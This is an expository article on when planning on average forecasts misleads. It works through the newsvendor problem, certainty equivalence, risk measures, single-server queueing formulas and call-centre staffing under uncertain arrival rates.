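# Variance-aware decision policies: when planning on averages misleads

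## What an average leaves out, and when that matters

A variance-aware policy is a rule for making decisions under uncertainty that uses the spread of a forecast as well as its average. A mean-based plan treats every uncertain quantity as if it will equal its expected value. Shops, call centres, computing services and electricity grids all have to choose between the two, because they commit stock, staff or capacity before they know demand. The mean-based plan is attractive because it needs only one number from the forecaster and one ordinary optimisation, and for some problems mathematicians have proved that no other plan does better. For other problems it is an expensive mistake. Variance very often makes results worse, but that alone does not show that a planner who knows the variance should act differently.

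### The newsvendor problem

The newsvendor problem is the standard small example. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, describe a manager who has one chance to order stock before a short selling season. The manager sells any leftover stock at a loss and loses the profit from every customer who finds the shelf empty. Fashion retailers face roughly this problem, as do manufacturers choosing capacity for products that will soon be obsolete.

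Suppose that daily demand for a newspaper follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 100 copies and a standard deviation of 30. Each copy the seller is short costs 9, and each unsold copy costs 1. The mean is the average demand over many days. The variance is the average squared difference from the mean, here 900. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the typical difference in copies. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, here 0.3, and it lets a planner compare this newspaper's variability with that of a product that sells by the million. A quantile is the value that demand stays below with a stated probability. Demand is below about 138 copies on nine days in ten, so the 0.9 quantile, or 90th percentile, is about 138.

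The seller should order about 138 copies, the point at which the chance of selling one more has dropped to one in ten. Demand exceeds 100 on half of all days, so ordering one copy beyond 100 saves 9 half the time and wastes 1 the other half, an average gain of 4. Each further copy adds a smaller gain, until the expected saving (9 × 0.1) equals the expected waste (1 × 0.9).

The general rule is to order enough that the probability of meeting demand equals the shortage cost divided by the sum of the shortage and surplus costs, a ratio that Schweitzer and Cachon call the critical fractile. This rule holds for any distribution of demand, not just the bell curve. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) proves it by rewriting the expected cost as a constant plus a term that falls as the order grows, until the probability of meeting demand reaches the critical fractile, and rises after that.

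For normal demand Rossi, in *The Newsvendor problem*, derives the expected cost of any order in closed form, and the formula gives these figures for the newspaper:

| Copies ordered | Average shortage | Average surplus | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 120 |
| 120 | 4.5 | 24.5 | 65 |
| 138 | 1.5 | 39.5 | 53 |
| 160 | 0.3 | 60.3 | 63 |

Ordering the mean of 100 copies costs more than twice as much as the best order. Operations researchers call the difference, about 67 here, the value of the stochastic solution. An order of 160 is 22 copies too high but costs only 63, because an unsold copy costs less than a missed sale.

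When demand is normally distributed, the best order is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, and its cost is proportional to the standard deviation. The Python inventory library Stockpyl uses these formulas. The cost of ordering the mean is also proportional to the standard deviation, so a better forecast that halves the standard deviation halves both costs and leaves their ratio unchanged. That ratio depends only on how unequal the shortage and surplus costs are. If a missing copy cost 99 instead of 9, ordering the mean would cost about fifteen times as much as the best order.

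If both costs are instead 5, the critical fractile is one half, and the best order is the median, which for a bell curve is also the mean. The seller orders 100 and pays 120 a day on average, the same as with the earlier mean-based plan. This time, using the forecast's spread could not have reduced that cost.

People who face lopsided costs tend to order too close to mean demand. Schweitzer and Cachon gave MBA students a product that sold for 12 francs, with demand equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. When the product cost 3 francs, the best order was 225, and the students ordered about 177 on average. When it cost 9 francs, the best order was 75, and they ordered about 134. Risk aversion cannot explain this, because it would have lowered both orders. Anchoring on mean demand and adjusting too little would produce the pattern, and so would trying to keep the gap between order and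 demand small. Davis and Flicker (2023), in *Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"*, repeated the experiment with 40 students at each of two universities and got averages of 196 and 131 at one, and 178 and 135 at the other.

How much the habit reduces profit depends on the product's margin. On the high-profit product, an order of 177 earns an expected 970 francs a round, while the best order would earn 1,017, a difference few managers would notice. On the low-profit product, an order of 134 earns about 46 francs, while the best order would earn 114 and an order of 150 about 3.

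It is less clear whether practice cures the habit. Feedback and training did not help in the original experiments, but *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, from the Culverhouse College of Business, describes a later paper in which experience reduced the pull towards the mean. Older language models have shown a similar weakness. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B the same task. GPT-4's average order was 182 for the high-profit product and 175 for the low-profit one, where an order of 175 loses money on average. Biases persisted even when the prompt included the formula for the best order. All three models are several generations behind those of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

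### Jensen's inequality

If the newspaper seller orders 100 copies and exactly 100 customers arrive, the cost is zero, but the average cost of that order is 120. A simpler version of the example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose demand is either 70 or 130, with equal chances. The mean is still 100, but demand never equals it. An order of 100 either leaves 30 spare copies, at a cost of 30, or falls 30 short, at a cost of 270, so the average cost is 150.

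Jensen's inequality is the general result that the average of a convex cost is at least as large as the cost at the average. A function is convex if its graph bends upwards, or has kinks that turn upwards, so that a line segment joining two points of the graph never passes below it. The proof uses a straight line that touches the graph at the mean and lies nowhere above it. The average value of the line is its value at the mean, which is also the cost at the mean. Since the cost is never below the line, its average cannot be lower than this value. The two sides are equal when the cost is straight over the whole range that demand can take. For a smooth curve and a modest spread, the gap is roughly half the curvature multiplied by the variance. The inequality is reversed for a concave function, which bends downwards.

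By Jensen's inequality, a planner with convex costs who budgets from the average will overspend on average, even with an unbiased forecast. But the inequality compares two costs of the same decision, the cost at the average outcome and the average cost across all outcomes. Whether a different decision would have been cheaper depends on the shape of the cost in a different way.

### When the variance changes the cost and nothing else

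Replace the newsvendor's costs with the square of the error. An order of x when demand turns out to be D now costs (x − D)². This function is convex, so Jensen's inequality applies in full. Write the error as the distance from x to the mean plus the distance from the mean to D. Squaring the sum gives the two squares and a cross term, and the cross term averages to zero because demand falls above and below its mean in equal measure. What remains is:

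expected cost = (x − mean)² + variance

The seller controls only the first term, which is zero when x equals the mean. The best order is therefore 100 whether the standard deviation is 30 or 60, although the lowest achievable cost rises from 900 to 3,600. Ordering 138, which was right for the newsvendor with lopsided costs, would add more than 1,400 to the cost here with no benefit.

The two problems differ in how the value of one more copy depends on demand. Under squared error, that value changes in a straight line as demand changes, so its average depends only on mean demand. For the newsvendor, one more copy is worth 9 if it sells and minus 1 if it doesn't, so its average value depends on the probability that it sells. A curved cost is enough for variance to raise the average cost, but variance changes the best decision only if the marginal cost is also nonlinear in the uncertain quantity.

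Herbert Simon extended the squared-error result in 1956 to plans made over many periods, and Theil (1957) generalised it in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*. Under this result, called certainty equivalence, the first action of the best strategy is the one a planner would choose after replacing every uncertain quantity with its mean. The result covers only the first action because later ones can respond to new information. Each period, the planner forecasts again and repeats the calculation. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Theil credits the original theorem to Simon and describes the method as two separate steps, first optimising while ignoring uncertainty and then substituting forecasts into the answer. He cites running a paint factory as one application.

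The theorem has four conditions. Costs must be quadratic. The dynamics must be linear, meaning the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, plus noise. The noise must be additive, so the planner's action does not change its size. No limit on stocks, flows or actions may bind.

Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli (2014), in *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems*, show why the conditions work together. Suppose the cost from tomorrow onwards is a quadratic function of tomorrow's state. Substituting the linear dynamics gives a cost in which the disturbance appears only to the first power in some terms and squared, by itself, in one other. On average, the first-power terms equal their values at the mean disturbance, and the squared term adds a constant that no action can change. The best action today is therefore the same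 with or without the noise. It is also a linear function of the state, so the cost from today onwards is quadratic too, and the same argument applies to each earlier day.

QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a lecture with code, checks this numerically. A quantity carries 90% of its value into the next period, and a controller can push it back towards zero. Both the quantity's deviation from zero and the push are penalized by their squares. As the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 3, the best rule is always to push back by about 0.52 of the current deviation. The expected discounted penalty from the noise, however, grows with its variance, from 0 to about 250.

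Monetary policy is a less artificial example. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) cites a euro-area model that Peersman and Smets estimated in 1999, in which the central bank sees the state of the economy only through noisy measurements. The noise raises the bank's loss from 1.03 to 1.60. The best rule for setting interest rates is the same as it would be without noise, except that it responds to estimates of the economy's state.

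Each condition can fail. Noise is not additive when the uncertainty multiplies the action, and a more cautious action is then better, as William Brainard showed for economic policy in 1967. Suppose a planner needs a total effect of 10, each unit of action has an average effect of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the loss is the square of the miss. A plan based on the mean uses 10 units. But each further unit adds variance as well as effect, so the best choice is 8 units.

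Chuang and colleagues prove that when there is only one decision to make, the mean-based plan stays optimal even if today's action is limited. The plan can fail when a limit may bind later. Suppose an operator can add water to a tank today, at a cost equal to the square of the amount. Tomorrow, demand will be 10 litres above or below its expected level, with equal chances, and any remaining imbalance will cost the square of its size. If the operator can make no correction tomorrow, or can correct freely in both directions, the best addition today is zero, as the mean suggests. But if the operator can freely release surplus water and cannot bring more in, only a shortage is costly. Adding nothing today then costs 50 on average, while adding 3.3 litres costs 33. Today's best decision changes because the operator's recourse, meaning what can still be changed after the uncertainty is resolved,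 works in only one direction.

The limits may be too far away to matter in practice. For a building heated and cooled through its floor slabs, Chuang and colleagues found that the mean-based controller was optimal over the whole operating range.

Planning on expected values can be optimal even when the four conditions don't all hold. *Semilinear Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives an example in which the cost is linear in the state and even the multipliers in the dynamics are random. Expected values are enough in this case because the average of a linear function equals the function evaluated at the average.

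Outside such cases, a mean-based plan may still be good enough. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) prove that when the cost is a distance between the action and the uncertain quantity, the mean-based plan's expected cost is at most three times that of the best plan. The bound is tight. For example, suppose a planner must choose between −1 and +1, and the unknown quantity will be −1 with 99% probability and 99 otherwise. The mean is 0, so a mean-based planner is indifferent between the two actions, but the expected cost is 1 for −1 and 2.96 for +1. The bound doesn't apply to the newsvendor, whose lopsided cost is not a distance in this sense, so the penalty there could reach a factor of fifteen.

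In *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) bound the loss for a planner who cannot see the true state and acts on an estimate as if it were exact. The bound shrinks with the estimation error, provided that costs and dynamics change smoothly with the state. They also point out that such a planner will never choose to take a measurement that has a cost, however small.

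### Ways of putting the spread into a decision

The simplest variance-aware policy is a safety margin: the mean plus some multiple of the standard deviation. The newspaper seller's best order was of this kind, with a multiple of 1.28. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) examines an inventory rule, designed by a language model, that works the same way. The rule orders enough to raise the expected stock to a target, then adjusts the order by a multiple of that stock's standard deviation. When the multiple is zero, it becomes a mean-based rule already familiar in the field. With any margin, the multiple is hard to choose, and a round number picked by custom has no particular connection to the costs.

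A chance constraint fixes a probability instead. The seller might insist on meeting all demand on at least 95% of days, which requires stocking the 95th percentile of demand, about 149 copies. This target implicitly treats a missing copy as 19 times as costly as a spare one, because 95% is the critical fractile for that ratio. A chance constraint also counts a shortage of one copy and a shortage of fifty as the same failure.

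Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome across a stated share of the worst cases, so it reflects how bad those cases are. On the busiest tenth of days, demand for the newspaper averages about 153 copies, so an order of 138 falls short by about 15 on average. If demand had a heavy tail, in which rare, very large values dominate the total, the 90th percentile could still be 138 while the average beyond it was several times higher. A planner can also apply CVaR to costs, and *Newsvendor Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimisation* (2022) gives a closed formula for the order that minimises it.

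Planning with scenarios means listing possible futures, weighting each by its probability, and choosing the decision with the lowest average cost across the list. Given 1,000 equally likely demand figures sorted from smallest to largest, the newspaper seller would pick the 900th, so the method reproduces the quantile rule without needing a formula for the distribution. It can also include recourse, because the planner can work out the best correction separately in each scenario. Planning on the mean is the special case where the mean is the only scenario. Using more scenarios takes more computation, and the list can easily miss the rare futures that matter most.

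Worst-case planning replaces probabilities with a range of outcomes and minimises the largest cost within that range. If demand can lie anywhere from 40 to 160, the answer is 148 copies, where the cost is 108 at either extreme. The answer depends entirely on the range, and a wider range protects against events that may never happen. In the linear-quadratic setting, this kind of caution fits surprisingly well with the older theory. Hansen and Sargent show in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* that a planner who distrusts the model can keep Simon and Theil's optimisation step and change only the forecasts that go into it.

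### The flaw in variance penalties

Choosing whatever minimises the expected cost plus some weight times the variance penalises spread, but it can lead to a plainly worse option. Finance has used this method since Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory of 1952, with returns in place of costs.

A policy that minimizes the mean cost plus 0.5 times the variance will select a certain cost of 10 over an even chance of 0 or 10. The certain cost has no variance, so its score is 10. The gamble has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so its score is 5 + 12.5 = 17.5. The certain cost gets the lower score even though the gamble never costs more than 10 and costs nothing half the time.

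Part of the trouble is that variance is measured in squared units of money, so the ranking can depend on the currency. When the same sums are counted in tens, the certain cost scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.625, which reverses the choice. Penalising the standard deviation instead fixes the units, but it can still rank a gamble below a certain cost that the gamble could never exceed. With a weight of 0.5 again, a 90% chance of paying 10 and a 10% chance of paying nothing scores 9 + 1.5 = 10.5, which ranks worse than paying 10 for certain.

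The underlying fault is that good surprises raise variance just as bad ones do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, repeat a well-known example in terms of gains. One investment pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal chances; another pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. Subtracting the variance from the mean gives 1.25 for the first and about 0.56 for the second, so an investor using this criterion turns down a possible extra unit of money. An earlier fix, from Maccheroni and colleagues in 2009, in effect ignores gains above a cap, which is 2.5 in this example, so the two investments tie. Wang and colleagues modify the criterion further so that the better investment always ranks higher.

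Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, trace the dispute over mean-variance analysis to the insurance theorist Karl Borch, who concluded in the 1970s that nobody should take it seriously in practice. They think he went too far. Without further assumptions, ranking options by mean and variance amounts to maximising an expected quadratic utility. A quadratic utility that rises at first must eventually fall, so beyond some point more money counts as a loss. The problem does not arise if all the options follow bell curves, because the mean and variance then describe each option completely. It becomes serious for lopsided outcomes, such as a cost that is usually small and occasionally enormous.

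CVaR avoids this particular error. If one option never costs more than another, the average cost of its worst tenth of outcomes cannot be higher either. In the example with the even chance, both options have a CVaR of 10 over the worst tenth of outcomes, and a planner who breaks the tie by expected cost takes the gamble.

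## A single queue near full capacity

A server, such as a clerk, machine or computer, that can do more work than arrives on average will still have a queue, because it cannot save idle time for later. Suppose every job takes exactly one minute and nine jobs arrive every ten minutes on average. If they came at even intervals, about 67 seconds apart, no job would ever wait. If they come at random, none may arrive for five minutes and then four in the sixth. Three of those four must wait, because the server could not start on them during the quiet minutes.

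Each job's wait equals the previous job's wait, plus the previous job's service time, minus the gap between the two arrivals. If the result is negative, the wait is zero. This floor makes the wait convex, so Jensen's inequality applies. An unusually short gap adds to the wait, but an unusually long one cannot take it below zero. A mean-based plan predicts no waiting as long as utilisation, the share of capacity that average demand takes up, is below 100%. Here it is 90%.

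A queue with little spare capacity recovers slowly from a backlog. At 90% utilisation, the drift, or average gap between capacity and demand, is only a tenth of a minute of work per minute. By the approximation in *A Survey of Parameter and State Estimation in Queues* (2020), a backlog of ten one-minute jobs then takes about 100 minutes to clear, compared with about 20 minutes at 50% utilisation.

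### The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula

Felix Pollaczek in 1930 and Aleksandr Khinchine in 1932 worked out the mean wait for a single server that takes jobs in order of arrival:

mean wait = utilisation / (1 − utilisation) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean service time

Here c is the coefficient of variation of the service time. The formula is exact when jobs arrive as a Poisson process, that is, independently of one another and at a steady average rate. The first factor measures congestion and is 1 at 50% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The second measures variability and is one half if all jobs take the same time and 5.5 if c² is 10. The third converts the result to minutes.

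The derivation is short. A newcomer must wait for the jobs already in the queue and for the rest of the job in service. The average number of jobs in the queue equals the arrival rate times the mean wait, a result called Little's law. Multiplying that number by the mean service time shows that the queued jobs represent, on average, utilisation × mean wait. The newcomer also finds the server busy with a probability equal to the utilisation, and then has to wait out the remainder of the current job. So:

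mean wait = utilisation × mean wait + utilisation × mean remainder

Solving for the mean wait gives the congestion factor times the mean remainder.

If every job takes one minute, the mean remainder is half a minute. If job lengths vary, it is longer, because a newcomer is more likely to arrive during a long job than a short one. Suppose 40 jobs in every 41 take half a minute and the other takes 21 minutes. The mean is still one minute, and c² is 10. The long jobs take up just over half of the server's busy time, so a newcomer who finds the server busy has a slightly better than even chance of arriving during a long job, which then has 10.5 minutes left on average. The mean remainder across both kinds of job is 5.5 minutes.

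For a mean service time of one minute, the formula gives these mean waits, in minutes:

| Utilisation | c² = 0 | c² = 1 | c² = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 80% | 2 | 4 | 22 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 19 | 104.5 |

Cooper, Niu and Srinivasan (1998), in *Some Reflections on the Renewal-Theory Paradox in Queueing Theory*, point out two consequences that most people find odd. Waits can be arbitrarily long at any utilisation, however low, if service times vary enough, yet this variability has no effect on how many jobs wait. At 50% utilisation, half of all jobs wait whether c² is 0 or 10, but their average wait is 1 minute when c² is 0 and 11 minutes when it is 10.

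Near full capacity, small changes in service time have large effects on response time. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) gives the rule that, at 90% utilisation, cutting the service time by one millisecond cuts the mean response time (waiting plus service) by 100 milliseconds. This is correct when c² is 1. By the same formula, the saving is about 50 milliseconds when service times are constant and about 545 milliseconds when c² is 10.

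### What a planner should change

If a planner can't change the demand, the server or the order of service, knowing c² only improves the forecast of the wait. The variance matters to the decision once the planner can choose how heavily to load the server. Suppose the mean wait must not exceed 9 minutes. With c² of 1, the server can run at 90% utilisation. With c² of 10, it can run at only about 62%, so the planner must turn away nearly a third of the jobs that could otherwise have been accepted. The planner could instead keep all 0.9 jobs a minute by buying a server about 32% faster. That server could run at 68% utilisation, rather than 62%, because it also shortens every job in the queue.

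Shortening a server's average break can even make waits longer. Suppose a server takes a break whenever the queue is empty, and another if the queue is still empty when it returns. Cooper and colleagues show that this adds to the average wait the average time left in a break at a random moment during it. If breaks average one minute with c² of 10, they add 5.5 minutes. Lengthening every break by 2.2 minutes reduces this to about 3.2. The total time on break depends only on the spare capacity, so the server takes fewer breaks when they are longer, and less of the break time falls in the very long ones. Cooper and colleagues also cite numerical examples by Sarkar and Zangwill in which a server visited several queues in turn, and reducing the average time to switch between queues made waits longer.

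### A fast server or a steady one

A dispatcher has to send all jobs to one of two servers. Server A averages one minute a job with c² of 10, like the server with the occasional 21-minute job. Server B always takes 1.2 minutes. A mean-based plan chooses A. These are the mean total times, waiting plus service, in minutes:

| Jobs per minute | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
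| 0.3 | 3.36 | 1.54 |
| 0.6 | 9.25 | 2.74 |
| 0.8 | 23.0 | 15.6 |
| 0.83 | 27.9 | 150.6 |

B is slower on average, so at 0.6 jobs a minute its utilisation is 72% against A's 60%, but jobs still get through B in less than a third of the time they take at A. Ranking the servers by their means gives the right answer only below about 0.04 jobs a minute, where there is hardly any queue, and above about 0.81. B can handle at most 0.83 jobs a minute, and its queue grows without limit as demand approaches that rate. Between 0.04 and 0.81, where most servers would run, jobs get through B faster despite its worse mean.

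If both servers had the same coefficient of variation, their mean service times would have been enough to choose between them. The faster server would have the shorter wait and the shorter service time at every arrival rate.

If the dispatcher can use both servers, each with its own queue, the best way to divide the jobs depends on the variance. When jobs arrive at 0.6 a minute, the random split with the lowest mean total time, about 1.9 minutes, sends 27% of them to A and the rest to B. A planner who assumed that A always takes one minute would send it 61% of the jobs, and the mean total time would be 3.1 minutes.

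Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply the same comparison to office work. In their example, a person takes an hour on average to do a task by hand, with c² of 0.10. With an AI draft, the same task takes 0.85 hours of human time on average, but c² rises to 1.25 because some errors escape review and come back as lengthy corrections. When fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour, they wait longer with AI than without it. But AI also saves nine minutes on the task itself, so the total time, including the wait, is longer with AI only between about 0.48 and 0.67 tasks an hour, and by little more than a minute at worst. Because both methods draw on the same team, Bartolucci and Vivo find that the mean wait is shortest when one method is used for every task.

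They also warn that c² is the hardest of these quantities to measure because it depends on rare events. In the example with one 21-minute job in 41, a sample of 40 jobs has a 37% chance of containing no long job. The planner would then estimate c² as zero and the mean service time as half a minute.

### Kingman's approximation

Many queues receive jobs in bursts, or by appointment, and the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula does not cover them. In 1961 John Kingman found an approximation that does:

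mean wait ≈ utilisation / (1 − utilisation) × (c²(arrivals) + c²(service))/2 × mean service time

The new term, c²(arrivals), is the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals. It is 1 for a Poisson process, which gives the earlier formula, and 0 for perfectly even arrivals. *Diffusion approximation for stationary analysis of queues and their networks* (2014) recounts that Kingman worked out the distribution that rescaled waiting times approach as utilisation nears 100%. This distribution depends only on the means and variances of the gaps and service times.

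Whitt and You (2019), in *The advantage of indices of dispersion in queueing approximations*, report how far the true mean can lie from the approximation when a planner knows only those means and variances. With both squared coefficients equal to 4 and a mean service time of one minute, their figures convert to these waits, in minutes:

| Utilisation | Approximation | Shortest possible | Longest possible |
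|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 4 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 90% | 36 | 18 | 39 |
| 99% | 396 | 198 | 401 |

At low utilisation the approximation can be far too high or too low. Near capacity, it can still be twice the true wait but can hardly fall below it, and overestimating is the safer error for someone setting capacity. The shortest waits occur when almost all gaps between arrivals are nearly equal and a very rare one is enormous. The gaps have a large variance, but jobs hardly ever bunch together. Whitt and You regard this case as something of an anomaly. Most of the uncertainty comes from the arrivals. If they are Poisson, the mean and variance of the service time determine the mean wait exactly.

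### Percentiles, correlation and infinite variance

A service target usually concerns the slowest few jobs rather than the average one. Kingman (1962), in *On Queues in Heavy Traffic*, proved that the wait near full capacity approximately follows an exponential distribution, whose 95th percentile is about 3 times the mean and 99th about 4.6 times. A queue with a mean wait of 9 minutes at 90% utilisation should therefore keep one job in twenty waiting more than 27 minutes, and one in a hundred more than 41. If service times are exponential, the exact figures are 29 and 45 minutes. The approximation fails at low utilisation, where most jobs don't wait at all.

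The usual form of Kingman's approximation also assumes that the gaps between arrivals are independent of each other. According to *Using Robust Queueing to Expose the Impact of Dependence in Single-Server Queues*, dependence is common where one queue feeds another. Whitt and You simulated nine queues in a row, the first eight at 60% utilisation and the last at 90%, with very bursty arrivals at the first (a squared coefficient of variation of 8). With one job arriving per minute on average, the mean wait at the last queue was 29.2 minutes. A standard method that describes each arrival stream by its mean and variance predicted 8.9 minutes.

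The method failed because the first eight queues smooth out only short bursts. No server can release jobs faster than it finishes them, so by the ninth queue the individual gaps between arrivals look almost as regular as those of a Poisson process. But a busy hour at the first queue still becomes a busy hour at the last, and a queue at 90% utilisation recovers too slowly to absorb it. A better measure is the variance of the number of arrivals in a long period, divided by the mean. Near capacity, this ratio can replace c²(arrivals) in Kingman's approximation. Here the ratio is 8, and the approximation gives 36.4 minutes, which is too high but much closer. A newer method that tracks the ratio over periods of every length gave 29.1 minutes, but with a different pattern of arrivals it predicted 27.2 minutes when the simulated wait was 19.6.

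Some service times have infinite variance. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a job lasts longer than t falls as a power of t. If the power is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives an infinite mean wait at any utilisation. Heyman (2000) thought that a queue with a very large service-time variance might be suitable for sizing equipment for web traffic, where file sizes have such tails. Individual waits are still finite, and Cohen (1998), in *A heavy-traffic theorem for the GI/G/1 queue*, worked out how they grow near capacity. Halving the spare capacity roughly quadruples the typical wait when the power is 1.5, but only doubles it when the variance is finite.

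### Tests on computing hardware

Recent tests come mostly from AI computing and use extended versions of these formulas, because the hardware processes many jobs at once. Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, modelled a language model server with Poisson arrivals and compared the predictions with measurements on H100 processors at light to moderate load. For the two language models they tested, the predicted average time between pieces of output was wrong by about 5% and 8%. The predicted time to the first piece, which includes time spent in the queue, was wrong by 14% and 16%. They then used the queueing model to set how many copies of the server to run as demand rose fourfold. This method missed a delay target in 7 of 127 checks. A rival method that did not account for delay used fewer copies and missed in 27 of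 128.

Ramani and Tantawi cite a 213-day record of requests to Azure's OpenAI services in which arrivals were burstier than a Poisson process, and the degree of burstiness changed sharply from one 20-minute period to the next. Their model assumes Poisson arrivals, so it would underestimate delays under such traffic. They keep the assumption partly because the average rate is the only arrival statistic that a controller can measure continuously with little overhead. Because the direction of the error is known, an operator can allow for it by setting a stricter delay target.

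On a shared cluster of processors, the formula instead predicted waits that were too long. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2026) compares observed waits with a version of the formula for many servers sharing one queue, where jobs wait less than they would for a single server. The predictions were 2.3 times too high at 72% utilisation and 18 times too high at 27%, where the actual waits were close to zero. One reason is that the cluster lets a job start before an earlier one that is still blocked, while the formula assumes that jobs start strictly in the order they arrive.

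*inference-fleet-sim* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked a similar formula against simulations of language-model services. For ordinary chat, the formula overestimated the 99th percentile of delay by 8–14%. Very long jobs caused a more dangerous error. For invented coding-agent traffic, with jobs lasting from 10 to 300 seconds, the formula approved 24 processors running at only about 30% utilisation. In the simulation, their 99th percentile of delay was 1,052 milliseconds, which narrowly missed the one-second target.

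## Staffing a call centre when the number of calls is uncertain

A large group of agents can work much closer to full capacity than a single agent can, because random variations in demand partly cancel out. Suppose a call centre receives 20 calls a minute on average, and the average call lasts five minutes. Its offered load, R, is the arrival rate times the mean call length, or 20 × 5 = 100. This is the average number of agents who would be busy if no caller ever had to wait. A manager who planned on averages would schedule 100 agents.

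### Pooling and the square-root rule

Imagine for a moment that the centre has unlimited agents and that every call lasts exactly five minutes. The agents who are busy now are the ones whose calls arrived in the last five minutes. If calls arrive as a Poisson process, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation is therefore the square root of 100, or 10 agents. The same is true if calls vary in length, as long as they average five minutes. This suggests a staffing rule with a margin of b standard deviations:

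agents = R + b × √R

Hong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing under Taylor's Law*, trace the rule to Erlang's formula of 1917 and to a limit that Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt proved in 1981. With a limited number of agents, callers who find everyone busy stay on the line and add to the load, so more of them wait than the unlimited case suggests. Halfin and Whitt let R grow while b stayed fixed. With exponential call lengths and callers who never hang up, the share who have to wait approaches

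1 / (1 + b × Φ(b)/φ(b))

where φ(b) is the height of the standard bell curve at b and Φ(b) is the area under the curve to the left of b. About half of callers wait when b is 0.5, 22% when b is 1 and fewer than 3% when b is 2.

With b equal to 1, a centre with a load of 100 needs 110 agents, a margin of 10%, and one with a load of 10,000 needs 10,100, a margin of 1%. The share of callers who wait is nearly the same in both (24% and 22%), but those callers wait an average of 30 seconds in the smaller centre and 3 seconds in the larger. A hundred separate centres with a load of 100 each would need 11,000 agents in total. Pooling them saves 900 agents because independent variances add, so a hundredfold increase in load raises the standard deviation only tenfold.

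The pooled centre runs at 99% utilisation. At that utilisation, a single server handling the same kind of calls would have a mean wait of 99 times the average call length. The pooled centre could even do without a margin of extra agents if callers sometimes hang up. If callers are willing to wait five minutes on average, a centre with exactly R agents loses about 4% of its calls when R is 100, but only 0.4% when R is 10,000. Large centres can therefore staff close to the mean load, provided they know the arrival rate.

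### An uncertain arrival rate

Weather, a billing error or a news story can raise the arrival rate for a whole day. Suppose a forecast of the rate is unbiased but has a coefficient of variation, c, of 10%. The load then varies for two reasons. For any given rate, the number of busy agents still has the Poisson variance, which averages R. This part is queueing noise. The rate itself also moves the load up or down, with a standard deviation of cR. Adding the two variances gives

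variance of the load = R + (cR)²

| Offered load | Queueing noise (√R) | Error from the rate (0.1R) | Combined standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 14.1 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 100 | 105 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,005 |

The two sources of variation are equal when √R = cR, or R = 1/c². This crossover load is 100 if the rate is uncertain by 10%, 25 if it is uncertain by 20%, and 10,000 if it is uncertain by 1%. Below the crossover, most of the variation is queueing noise. Far above it, a square-root margin helps very little. For example, if the rate is uncertain by 10%, a centre with an expected load of 10,000 and 10,100 agents would have too few agents for the day's average load on about 46% of days.

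Pooling doesn't reduce this error if the same cause affects all callers. If the hundred smaller centres had independent forecast errors of 10% each, merging them would cut the combined error to 1%. But if one storm raises the call rate everywhere, the combined error stays at 10%.

### What call records show

The best-known evidence comes from an Israeli bank's small call centre. In *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005) examined records of every call during 1999, including about 450,000 from people who asked for an agent. They divided the day into blocks as short as six minutes and tested whether calls within a block followed a Poisson process. They found no evidence against a Poisson process in the 420 calls received between 11:12 and 11:18 on weekdays in November and December. A test on about 48,000 calls detected a very small departure from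 one.

The rate was much less regular from one day to the next. Brown and colleagues modelled the number of calls in each quarter-hour of 101 weekdays, using the time of day and the previous day's volume. Including that volume removed about half of the squared error in predicting the daily level. Even so, the predicted rate had a coefficient of variation of about 16% at midday and 25% in the early morning and late evening. The mean length of calls was easier to predict, with a coefficient of variation of 3–8%.

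With those figures, the crossover is at a load of 39 at midday and 16 at the start and end of the day. The bank had at most 13 regular agents on duty, so queueing noise was probably the larger problem there. At a centre with a thousand agents and equally poor forecasts, forecast error would be a much larger problem than queueing noise, although Brown and colleagues expected larger centres to forecast better.

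Data from New York City's 311 line for city services partly support them. Hong and colleagues divided 96 weekdays in 2017 into ten-minute periods and calculated the mean and variance of the number of calls in each period of the day. Arrivals were overdispersed, meaning that their variance exceeded their mean. Across the day, the variance grew roughly as the mean raised to the power 1.21. The exponent would be 1 for a Poisson process and would approach 2 for a fixed percentage error as the mean grew. This power law, which ecologists call Taylor's law, implies a margin proportional to R raised to the power 0.605. If the load grows a hundredfold, the margin grows about sixteenfold, so a 10% margin shrinks to 1.6%, compared with 1% for Poisson arrivals.

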